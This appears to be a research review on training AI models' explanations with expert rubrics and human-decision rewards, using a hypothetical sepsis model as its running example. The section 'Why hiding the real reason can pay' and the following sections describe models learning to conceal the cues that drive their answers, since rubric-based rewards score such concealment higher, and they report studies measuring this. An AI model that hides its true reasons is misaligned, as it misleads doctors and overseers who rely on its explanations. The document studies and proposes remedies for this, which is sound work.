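Hidden advice isn't always bad, since good evidence also suggests an answer. A patient's lactate of 3.1 rightly points a doctor towards sepsis, but the doctor can check the number and decide how much it matters. "Carefully balanced", by contrast, is mostly a judgement about the post, presented as an observation. It may also be harder to resist than an open verdict, because readers may not realize they are getting advice.

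A good test would be to look at posts the model misjudges. People should still get many of these right if the hints help them understand the evidence, but do worse than they would alone if the hints only indirectly give away the model's verdict. Shu and colleagues don't report results for these posts. Another test would be to take the hints away after a while and see whether people had improved at the task.

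The reward formula at least limits how persuasive the hints should be. Suppose the evidence in a post gives the model a 70% chance of being right when it says an AI wrote the post. Strong hints would lead 95% of readers to answer "AI", and milder hints would lead 70% to.

| | Readers' expected accuracy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Strong hints | 68% | 0.07 |
| Milder hints | 58% | 0.39 |

A reward equal to accuracy would favour the strong hints. The logarithm favours the milder ones because it heavily penalizes hints that are persuasive and wrong. In this simplified calculation, the best hints persuade exactly as many readers as the evidence justifies. Shu and colleagues list the logarithm as a limitation because they want to improve accuracy, but it might be an advantage for experts. GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group could weaken the effect, and the trial didn't test for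 it.

### What a version for experts would need

The biggest obstacle is getting enough decisions. If each radiologist judged 20 cases, as in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, 21,263 decisions would require more than 1,000 radiologists. At two minutes per case, that is about 700 hours. If experts are more consistent than volunteers, fewer decisions might be enough, but nobody knows how many.

The developers would also need reliable labels. A Reddit post from before ChatGPT almost certainly has a human author, but it is much harder to be certain which patients had sepsis. If a patient's label were wrong, the reward would favour explanations that lead doctors away from the right decision.

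Missing a case of sepsis is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary blood test, but the HD-RL trial treated both kinds of error as equally bad. The general framework allows errors to be weighted differently, so this should be one of the easier things to change.

A medical version would probably show the doctor its prediction, and its training data would have to include many cases where that prediction was wrong. Suppose the model predicts a low risk for a patient who later develops sepsis. The most useful explanation would include the patient's lactate of 3.1 even though it counts against the prediction, because it might lead the doctor to overrule the model. A reward based on the doctor's decision would encourage including it. T-FIX would give the claim no credit, since it only counts claims that help explain the model's answer.

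HD-RL would still need experts' criteria, because its reward depends only on what the reader decides. An explanation that led a doctor to the right decision by citing a made-up symptom would get the same reward as one that cited a real symptom. One solution would be to give the reward only to explanations whose claims all match the patient's record.

Finally, a trial would need to show that doctors make better decisions because they understand the case better. It could compare four groups: doctors who work alone, doctors who see only the model's prediction, doctors who see it with an explanation trained on a rubric, and doctors who see it with an explanation trained on decisions. The doctors would make their own diagnosis first, given what Xu and colleagues found about the order. The most informative result would be how often each group rejected the model's wrong predictions, and whether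 it also rejected more of the right ones.

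## Does an explanation that follows the principles still describe the model?

An explanation can follow experts' principles without describing how the model reached its answer. A judge model applying experts' criteria can use the explanation and the patient's record, but it has no access to the process that produced the answer. T-FIX, for example, doesn't measure faithfulness. Training a model on such a score might make its reasoning more like an expert's, or it might change only the wording of its explanations.

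### Why hiding the real reason can pay

Suppose developers take the entry-counting sepsis model and use the T-FIX score as the reward for its explanations.

1. The model predicts a high risk because the record has 212 entries.
2. It could write, "The record has 212 entries, the temperature is 102°F and the heart rate is 118." The claim about the entries matches no criterion, so the explanation scores (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.67.
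3. It could also leave the entries out, which raises the score to 1.
4. GRPO makes the second version more likely, even if the temperature and heart rate had no effect on the prediction.
5. The doctor reads about a fever and a fast pulse, agrees that both matter, and never finds out about the entries.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues) gives a real example of such an explanation, though no rubric was involved. GPT-5.2 justified a moral decision by saying that it doesn't take active measures that cause harm. When the researchers swapped the genders in the question, the model chose the harmful measure, and its explanations never mentioned gender. Many ethicists would accept the stated principle, so the explanation might well have scored full marks on a rubric.

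Experts can benefit from seeing a model's reasons even when those reasons are bad. The intensive-care doctors who found a dosing system's variables physiologically implausible could object only because the researchers had shown them the variables. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". Anyone who knows this poor rule can predict when the model will refuse too much or too little. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* that an accurate account of why a model erred helps people audit and correct it. A rubric that discourages explanations from giving any unapproved reason would remove these warnings without fixing the model's reasoning.

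### The forbidden cue

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested whether rewards encourage this kind of concealment. They used general-purpose reward models, which score a response's overall quality, instead of experts' rubrics. Like a judge with a rubric, these models have only the text to score.

In one task, Llama 3.1 8B filled in the missing pronoun in sentences such as "The client called the toolmaker after hearing a good review of ___ service". The researchers instructed it not to rely on stereotypes about jobs, then checked whether it still did by replacing "toolmaker" with "person" and running the model again. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the stereotypical answer only when the sentence named the job, and the explanation didn't mention that the job had influenced the answer.

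The other task was algebra. The prompt contained a "math book" that included the solution to the problem, and an instruction not to use the solutions. The second run replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem. Even before any further training, the model was 18.1 percentage points more accurate with the real solution in the prompt, but it mentioned using the solutions only 1.6 points more often.

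The researchers then trained the model on pairs of responses that a reward model had ranked. They also tried a remedy. Whenever removing the cue changed the answer, they added a sentence to the response before the reward model read it, admitting that the model had used the cue. A stricter version added the sentence only if the original answer was also the one the cue suggested. With the larger of two reward models, the shares of unfaithful explanations were:

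| | Pronouns | Algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.7% | 24.8% |
| Trained, reward model sees the response only | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Trained, admission added if the answer changed | 10.7% | 28.3% |
| Trained, stricter version | 12.3% | 23.6% |

The pronoun results support the argument well. Training increased concealment, and the added sentence more than reversed the increase. But ordinary training with the smaller reward model didn't increase concealment on this task (13.2%), so the effect depends on what the reward model scores highly. The algebra results are weaker throughout.

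The researchers added the admission whether or not the explanation already contained one. Leaving the cue out of the explanation therefore did not raise the model's reward, and the surest way to raise it was to stop using the cue. A hospital could try something similar by duplicating some routine entries in a record, running the sepsis model again, and telling the judge if the prediction changed. But the developers would first have to suspect that the number of entries mattered. Ferreira and colleagues consider finding good altered inputs a core difficulty, and they tested the remedy on only two tasks, where they had planted the cue or already knew what it was.

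### What if the answer depends on the explanation?

The five steps above assume that the model produces its answer and then writes a justification. If it writes the explanation first, the explanation becomes part of the input for the answer. A model that has learned to discuss lactate and inflammatory signs might then start to base its predictions on them, which is the kind of link the mortgage model was designed to ensure. In that case the rubric would have improved the reasoning as well as the wording.

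Mayne and colleagues note that, in existing work, explanations seem to be more faithful when the answer depends on them. They don't expect this to last, because more capable models will be able to do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Writing the explanation first isn't enough to make the answer depend on it. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote its reasoning before its answer but still used the forbidden cues, because it still had access to the prompt. A sepsis model's answer can likewise depend on the length of the record, whatever the model has just written about lactate. As with leakage in a concept bottleneck model, information can affect the answer in a way the expert doesn't see.

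An experiment could tell the two possibilities apart. Researchers would test the model before and after training it on the rubric, using patients whose predicted risk is close to the borderline, and make three edits:

| Edit | If only the wording changed | If the reasoning changed |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate 100 routine entries in the record | Risk rises as much as before training | Risk rises less, or not at all |
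| Lower the temperature in the record from 102°F to 98.6°F | Risk stays the same | Risk falls |
| Change "lactate 3.1" to "lactate 0.9" in the written explanation, then let the model answer | Risk stays the same | Risk falls |

The last edit is the hardest to interpret, because a model that checks the explanation against the record might find that they no longer match and ignore the explanation. The first edit is probably the most informative, because it tests the bad reason directly.

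As with experts' ratings, researchers would need to compare this model with a copy rewarded only for correct answers. Rewarding correct answers might by itself weaken the reliance on entries, for example if the training data came from hospitals with different record-keeping.

### Rewarding an honest mention

Developers can reward faithfulness directly instead of hoping that it follows from a rubric. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) insert a word or hint into a question and reward the model for mentioning it if and only if it changed the answer.

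In their illustration, a question asks why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers "to be helpful". When the researchers insert the word "secretly", the model switches to "to take credit". Its explanation should now mention the secrecy. If $I$ is 1 when the insertion changed the answer and 0 otherwise, and $M$ is 1 when the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 otherwise, the reward is

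$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I \\ 0 & \text{if } M \neq I \end{cases}$$

The researchers measure faithfulness over a whole dataset with the correlation between $I$ and $M$, which they call Phi-CCT. Suppose 50 insertions changed the answer and 50 didn't, and the explanations mention 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. The correlation is then (40 × 40 − 10 × 10)/(50 × 50) = 0.6. A model whose explanations mentioned every insertion, or none, would score zero.

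Before training, the models scored close to zero. After training with GRPO on randomly chosen words, Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.536 and Qwen3-8B reached 0.404. For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607. It reports the same two figures for a different test, in which fine-tuned models only had to predict whether a hint would change their answer. One pair may be a copying error, so the results for random words are safer to rely on.

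In this method, the model decides first and explains afterwards, and only the explanation is rewarded. The aim is for the explanation to match the model's reasoning, whether that reasoning is good or bad. But training can also change the model's answers. Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions mattered before training began and did not update those labels afterwards. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the answers shifting towards the original labels.

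The explanations also became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. The researchers warn that shorter explanations could leave out context people need, but they didn't measure plausibility. Honesty about one kind of influence barely carried over to another. Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training on random words, and Qwen showed no transfer. Developers would probably have to train on the influences they worry about.

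For the sepsis model, this reward would favour mentioning the number of entries whenever it changed the prediction, while the experts' rubric would favour leaving it out. The model could fully satisfy both only if it stopped using that number. Combining the two rewards might therefore improve the model's reasoning, provided that training can change its answers too.

### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

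Other researchers reward an explanation if a reader can use it to predict what the model will do, a property they call simulatability. (HD-RL instead rewards correct decisions by the reader.) Malladi and Srivastava, in *Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, used GRPO to train OPeX, an 8-billion-parameter model that explains other models. The reward combines two measures:

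- Recoverability is how well an explanation reproduces the other model's predictions on examples OPeX has seen. OPeX scored about 0.99.
- Simulatability is how well the explanation predicts the other model's behaviour on new inputs. OPeX scored about 0.85.

These scores were higher than those of GPT-4o, the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, and explanations written by people. In user studies, OPeX's explanations improved people's classification accuracy by 15% over competent alternatives. This is good evidence that the explanations are useful, but it doesn't measure how convincing people found them.

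Both measures concern behaviour, so an explanation could score well and still give the wrong cause. Patients with long records often have a fever, so the explanation "high risk if the temperature is above 100.4°F" might match the entry-counting model's predictions for 90 of 100 new patients. It would then have a simulatability of 0.9 and sound sensible to a clinician. The error would show up only in the other ten patients, such as those with long records and normal temperatures, so a good test needs many patients like them.

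The reader is usually a language model, because testing people is slow, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanation. A reader might also do well only because the explanation gives away the answer, which *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) discourages with a penalty during training. *WeNLEX* (2026), a study of chest x-ray explanations, measures how well its stand-in reader does with the image alone, which provides a useful baseline.

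Mayne and colleagues tested whether an explanation only has to be plausible to help readers predict a model's behavior. They replaced each model's explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The replacements helped readers less than the originals did, even when stronger models had written them. This suggests that models' explanations contain some real information about how they decide. Across 18 models, the models' own explanations removed up to a third of readers' prediction errors (for example, by raising accuracy from 70% to 80%), so most of the errors remained.

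### Explaining another agent's decision

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Translate Policy to Language*, train a language model to write explanations from which a reader can infer an agent's decision. The explainer sees the situation but not the decision, so it can't simply restate it. After each sentence $s_k$, the reward is the rise in the estimated probability that a reader would pick the real decision $a$:

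$$r(s_k) = p(a \mid s_1,\dots,s_k) - p(a \mid s_1,\dots,s_{k-1})$$

If a sentence about enemy positions raises the probability of "move east" from 0.3 to 0.7, its score is 0.4. Language models estimate these probabilities. The estimates are noisy, so the researchers train another model to produce cleaner ones.

In the combat game StarCraft II, GPT-4o read the explanations and identified the agent's actual move 76.4% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the best alternative method. Using the noisy estimates directly gave 64.0%. Masking any explicit statement of the move lowered the 76.4% slightly, to 74.3%, so most of the explanations didn't depend on stating the move.

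The other question-answering results are weaker evidence about faithfulness. In the tests on medicine, law and mathematics, the "decision" was the correct answer from the answer key, so the training rewarded good arguments for correct answers, whether or not any model had reasoned that way. The same is true of the human study, in which 45 people read explanations of maths problems and tried to infer the answer. They succeeded 89.2% of the time with the method's explanations, compared with 63.5% for the best alternative, and 60% rated the method's explanations the most logically sound. The explanations did not appear to lose plausibility, but we wouldn't expect them to when they only had to lead to the right answer.

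Even in StarCraft, the explainer is like a commentator watching a match. It could correctly predict that a unit will move east but give a reason that played no part in the agent's choice. Yang and colleagues describe such predictive accuracy as faithfulness from a functional and behavioural perspective, which is a fair but limited claim.

None of these studies measured how experts react when an honest explanation gives a reason they reject, which is the loss of plausibility that matters most here. Experts would presumably rate such an explanation badly, and they should, as long as the low rating counts against the model's reasoning and not against the explanation's honesty.

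### Right for reasons experts don't hold

So far the unapproved reason has been a bad one, but a model could also have learned something that experts don't know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero, which learned superhuman chess by playing against itself.

AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared its internal activations along the line of play it preferred, $z_t^+$, with those along a line it rejected, $z_t^-$. They then looked for a vector $v$, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that separates the two:

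$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Each vector is a candidate concept. The researchers kept only those that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero hadn't learned but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because those vectors didn't fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

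Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles beforehand and 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

This is promising but preliminary. Schut and colleagues point out that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. When the researchers taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, the concept puzzles worked better than randomly chosen positions, but they didn't make this comparison with the grandmasters.

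In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose to move a bishop to e3, which follows the usual advice to develop pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5. This provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, after which the bishop retreats to e3 anyway. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king vulnerable, so White can later give up the queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6.

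Suppose grandmasters had written a rubric with three criteria: develop pieces, control the centre, and don't trade a valuable piece for less valuable ones. AlphaZero could get a perfect T-FIX score for the explanation "Bishop to g5 develops a piece." That is true, but it leaves out the plan behind the move. An explanation that described the plan would score worse, because provoking the pawn matches no criterion and the queen sacrifice appears to violate one.

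Real grandmasters would write a better rubric than this, because they know about provoking weaknesses and about sound sacrifices. Schut and colleagues say that elements of the strategy are individually familiar. But the combination surprised the grandmaster, and a list of principles is least likely to cover that. The concepts also came without descriptions in words, and the grandmasters learned them from examples. Schut and colleagues wrote their own descriptions but doubt that these capture the concepts' full depth, so a rubric for text would have had little to score.

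It is hard to say how much of a model's knowledge lies outside experts' vocabulary. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human concepts could be read accurately from AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different model that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. Experts' principles may therefore describe how such a model represents the board better than how it chooses a move.

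This complicates the reply about writing the explanation first. If a rubric does change the reasoning, it could steer a sepsis model away from counting entries, but it could also steer a chess program away from a good idea like bishop to g5. Training that affects only the wording would hide that idea without removing it.

Developers could partly fix this by no longer penalizing unlisted reasons that pass a test like Cheah and colleagues'. If duplicating entries changes the sepsis prediction, the average would exclude the claim about 212 entries, and the explanation that includes it would score 2/2 instead of 2/3. Developers could apply the same test to the approved claims, so that citing the temperature would get credit only if it had affected the prediction. The expert would then see the unfamiliar reason and have to decide whether it was a discovery or a mistake. A grandmaster can do that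 by playing out the moves, but a doctor might need data from another hospital.

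## What if experts disagree or cannot state their principles?

A rubric works best when experts agree on what it should contain and can write it down. This can fail in three ways:

- **Different principles.** One doctor wants an explanation to include the evidence against sepsis, and another thinks that evidence is misleading.
- **Different applications.** Two doctors both require two signs of inflammation, but only one of them counts a borderline heart rate.
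- **Tacit knowledge.** A doctor rejects an explanation that meets every criterion and can't say what is wrong with it.

All three lower the agreement between experts' scores, so the scores alone may not reveal which problem a developer has.

### An average that suits nobody

Suppose two doctors set weights for a sepsis rubric and the developers average them.

| Criterion | Dr Reed | Dr Shah | Average |
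|---|---|---|---|
| Cites two signs of inflammation | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Mentions evidence against sepsis, such as normal blood pressure | +3 | −3 | 0 |

Dr Reed wants readers to see reasons to doubt the model. Dr Shah worries that a normal blood pressure reading will falsely reassure them, because blood pressure can stay normal early in sepsis. Under the averaged rubric, an explanation that cites two signs of inflammation scores 2 whether or not it mentions blood pressure. Both doctors think the second criterion matters most, and neither would accept a rubric that ignores it.

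If Dr Shah's weight were −2, the average would be +0.5, slightly in Dr Reed's favour. But Dr Shah's objection would have no effect when the explanations in a group differ only on this point. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so a difference of 0.5 would then train the model as strongly as a difference of 3.

### Psychiatrists with different priorities

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found such disagreement among three psychiatrists who rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute practice session with a shared rubric, they scored eight qualities from 1 to 5. Even so, the reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the qualities. A value of 1 would be perfect, and anything below 0.40 usually counts as poor.

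The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a response made the AI's limits clear. One gave high marks only if the response included a reminder that it came from an AI, and gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy. This second psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging their scores would give those 163 responses a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's view.

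In interviews, one psychiatrist described looking first for possible harm, another for whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third for cultural context. Splitting the criterion into narrower questions might help, because the psychiatrists could probably agree on whether a response "says that it is an AI" and whether it "suggests professional help". They would still disagree about how much each should count, but the weights would then show that disagreement.

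The results on harm are harder to interpret. The strictest psychiatrist's harm ratings averaged over 4.7, and the paper concludes that this psychiatrist saw the most potential for harm. But according to the methods section, 5 is the best score on every scale, which would make these ratings the most reassuring. If most responses scored near the top for safety, reliability may be low partly because the responses differed so little.

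Agreement can also be much higher on a similar subject. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), judge models and clinicians used a structured rubric to rate how chatbots handled suicide risk, and their agreement in robustness checks was 0.71 to 0.79.

### The same criterion, applied differently

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians about whether a response met a given criterion. The physicians used HealthBench's 34 physician-validated criteria, which should have left less room for disagreement about principles, but they still disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time.

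Differences between strict and lenient physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, so retraining a few harsh graders would barely help. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. Uncertainty in the medicine itself made practically no difference, with disagreement in 13.4% of cases. Filling in the missing context should therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the remaining variation may be individual inconsistency.

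Agreement was also low in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026), a study of explanations for automatic control systems, such as why the heating in a greenhouse came on before it got too cold. Four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists rated the explanations. Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa, was 0.26 for clarity, 0.14 for trust and 0.12 for accuracy.

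The researchers suggest that theorists value mathematical rigour while practitioners want something they can act on. This difference may explain the clarity ratings, but accuracy ratings should depend less on taste. Psychologists may lack the training to judge whether an explanation of a controller is correct.

The same experts preferred the new explanations to those from two standard methods in 62% to 71% of direct comparisons. Naagarajan and colleagues take this as a sign that experts agree on which explanations are better, even if they disagree on scores. But percentages like these don't require much agreement. If each expert independently chose the new method 65% of the time, two experts would make the same choice in only about 55% of comparisons (0.65² + 0.35²).

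### Judgement that experts can't explain

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (May 2026), Lin, Hirota and colleagues tested whether experts' stated criteria capture how they judge. Three language-processing researchers and six IT professionals scored business proposals generated from patents, on six qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They later described their criteria and explained some example scores. Lin and colleagues then tried to get a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce each expert's exact scores.

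One method edits the model's weights to insert information about the expert. With only the expert's professional background, the edited model matched 29% of scores on average. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered the average to 26%, and the match rate fell for seven of the nine experts. Also adding their reasoning about examples lowered the average to 24%.

Tacit knowledge is only one possible explanation for these results. The experts described their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalizing. The editing method was designed for inserting facts and may handle descriptions of judgement badly. The researchers also didn't try putting the criteria in the prompt or using a stronger model. A more direct test would be to give one expert's written criteria to a colleague and see whether the colleague could reproduce the scores.

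Examples were more useful than descriptions. Including a few scored proposals in the prompt raised accuracy for all nine experts, from 16% to 27% on average. The model may have learned judgement that the experts couldn't express, or just which scores each expert tends to give.

The experts weren't very consistent either. When they re-scored some proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one. The paper doesn't report how many scores were compared, and these percentages could come from as few as eight. If the 37.5% figure for unchanged scores is right, then for four of the nine experts, the best model matched their original scores more often than the experts matched their own.

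The paper also argues that qualities requiring outside knowledge are harder to imitate. Accuracy was only 4% for innovativeness, compared with 36% for technical validity. But it was 34% for market size, which also seems to require outside knowledge, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Matching the reasons as well as the verdicts

Experts who can't state a general principle can often say what is wrong with a particular text. Reasoning-Aligned Rubric Tuning (RART) uses this ability. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Netflix for short explanations of why the service recommends a title, and describe it in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*.

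1. Human raters pass or fail each explanation and give a reason for every failure.
2. A judge model does the same, using the current wording of the criterion.
3. Where both fail an explanation, another model checks whether their reasons match.
4. A further model rewrites the criterion to correct wrong verdicts, and also right verdicts with the wrong reason. The cycle repeats, and the developers keep the version that does best on separate examples.

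Suppose a doctor rejects the explanation "The patient has a fever and looks distressed" because distress isn't in the record, while the judge rejects it because it includes only one sign of inflammation. The verdicts match, but the judge would pass an explanation that included two signs and the invented distress. A wrong reason causes a further problem at Netflix, where the model that writes the explanations uses the judge's reasons to revise them.

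The researchers tested RART on three criteria against a version that learned only from wrong verdicts. RART made the judge better at catching bad explanations on two of them, though on one of these it also made the judge reject more good ones. On the third, the original wording already worked well and there was no clear difference.

RART is best suited to criteria that people and judges apply differently. It can also uncover some tacit knowledge. In weekly reviews, Netflix's raters found explanations that met every essential criterion but still seemed confusing or oddly framed. When a problem like this recurred, the company's writing experts revised the guidelines.

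RART doesn't help much when experts hold different principles, because the weekly reviews use the majority verdict of at least three raters. If two of the three psychiatrists thought a response didn't need to mention that it came from an AI, the judge would learn only their view. RART also hasn't been tested on professional explanations, where good reasons may be harder to get than for films.

### Adjusting the style for one reader

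Some disagreements are only about presentation. Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026), in *PONTE*, describe a system that adjusts four settings, each from 0 to 1: technical language, length, depth of analysis and practical advice. It starts from typical settings for the reader's role, and a language model turns the reader's comments into changes:

$$s_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}(s_t + 0.2\,\Delta_t)$$

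Here $s_t$ is the current list of settings and $\Delta_t$ is the requested change to each, from −1 to 1. If the technical setting is 0.5 and a reader strongly objects to the jargon, the setting falls to 0.3. The "clip" keeps every setting between 0 and 1.

PONTE then checks the new text against the output of a separate explanation method. The numbers must match, and the text must mention every feature that would have to change to alter the prediction. For one model explaining diabetes risk, these checks and revisions raised the share of complete explanations from 80% to 99%. A reader can therefore ask for a shorter text without losing these facts, although PONTE assumes the underlying explanation is reliable.

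In PONTE's small human tests, three people gave feedback while playing an assigned role, and usually reached the intended style in two or three rounds. Another 17 rated texts as if they were patients, clinicians, loan applicants or bank officers, and their impressions of the style were fairly close to the intended settings. The ratings show that readers notice the settings, but the tests don't show that PONTE can learn a real doctor's preferences or help the doctor make better decisions.

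It also wouldn't settle the disagreement between Dr Reed and Dr Shah, which is about evidence.

### Training for two kinds of expert

*Agentic Personas for Adaptive Scientific Explanations with Knowledge Graphs* (Nunes, Guerreiro and Pesquita, 2026) goes further and changes which evidence an explanation includes. To explain why an existing drug might treat another disease, the system finds chains of known relationships, such as the drug binding to a protein involved in that disease.

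Eleven biomedical experts gave 15 sets of written comments on such explanations. Software sorted the comments into two groups, and a language model wrote a persona for each. "Elena", based on 13 sets, wants a rigorous biological mechanism, while "Leo", based on two, wants a few clear connections. During reinforcement learning, GPT-4o-mini played one of the personas and rated chains for validity, completeness and relevance. The average rating was the reward. The researchers estimate that experts would need about 250 hours to give the same feedback.

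They then used three questions to match 22 new participants to a persona. Each participant compared ten pairs of explanations, with one in each pair from the persona-trained system and the other from the same system without a persona. The Elena group preferred the persona version 76.0% of the time and the Leo group 63.3%. The persona version's predictions were no less accurate.

This is good evidence that people liked the new explanations, but weaker evidence that matching them to a persona was the reason. The Leo and Elena groups never saw each other's explanations. Participants often found the original explanations too complex, so both groups might have preferred any simpler version. The persona also influenced the wording of the new explanations, so the choice of evidence may not be the only reason people preferred them.

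The personas may also not represent distinct kinds of expert. Leo's ratings correlated strongly (0.71 to 0.91) with ratings averaged over all the experts, which suggests that Leo is a good stand-in for experts in general rather than for a particular group. The three questions also assigned 12 of the 22 participants to Leo, although Leo came from only two of the 15 original sets of comments. Those 12 agreed poorly with one another when rating Leo's explanations.

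### Personal or shared principles?

Fitting an explanation to one expert could make it easier to read. For example, the surgeon and the family doctor who reviewed CLR-voyance's responses wanted very different lengths. But *Mind the Prompt* (2026) found that adapting explanations of plans made them more acceptable to non-experts and AI experts, and less acceptable to the four experts in finance and management. Four people are too few to show much, but they are the group most like the experts a developer would want to help.

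Fitting explanations to one expert can also reinforce that expert's mistakes. Suppose Dr Reed relies too heavily on normal blood pressure to rule out sepsis, and the developers use Dr Reed's ratings as the reward. The model will learn to mention normal blood pressure prominently whenever it predicts a low risk. Dr Reed will find these explanations clear and convincing, even for patients who are developing sepsis.

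Changing an explanation's style can have a similar effect if it removes caveats. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) adapts fact-checking explanations to readers while keeping the verdict fixed. In one case, about a photograph of a spotted zebra, a reader who likes to deliberate got a detailed explanation that included the limits of the evidence. A less deliberative reader got a short one that emphasized the verdict and the zebra's spots. If the verdict had been wrong, the second reader would have been less likely to notice.

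Personal principles also make explanations harder to compare. Two doctors discussing a patient might have read explanations that cite different evidence for the same prediction. T-FIX lets a hospital replace criteria it disagrees with, but a score of 0.8 under Dr Reed's list and 0.6 under Dr Shah's wouldn't show which explanation was better.

A reasonable compromise would be to let each expert choose an explanation's length, order and technical level, but hold all explanations to the same rules about accuracy, important evidence and uncertainty. If experts disagree about those rules, developers could keep separate rubrics and report each score instead of averaging them.

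Some of these disagreements can be tested. Dr Reed and Dr Shah disagree partly about whether mentioning normal blood pressure leads doctors to miss sepsis, and an experiment could test this. The psychiatrists' disagreement about what an AI should tell a vulnerable person also depends on their values, so more data might not resolve it. A developer would have to choose between the psychiatrists' principles and tell users which ones the model follows.
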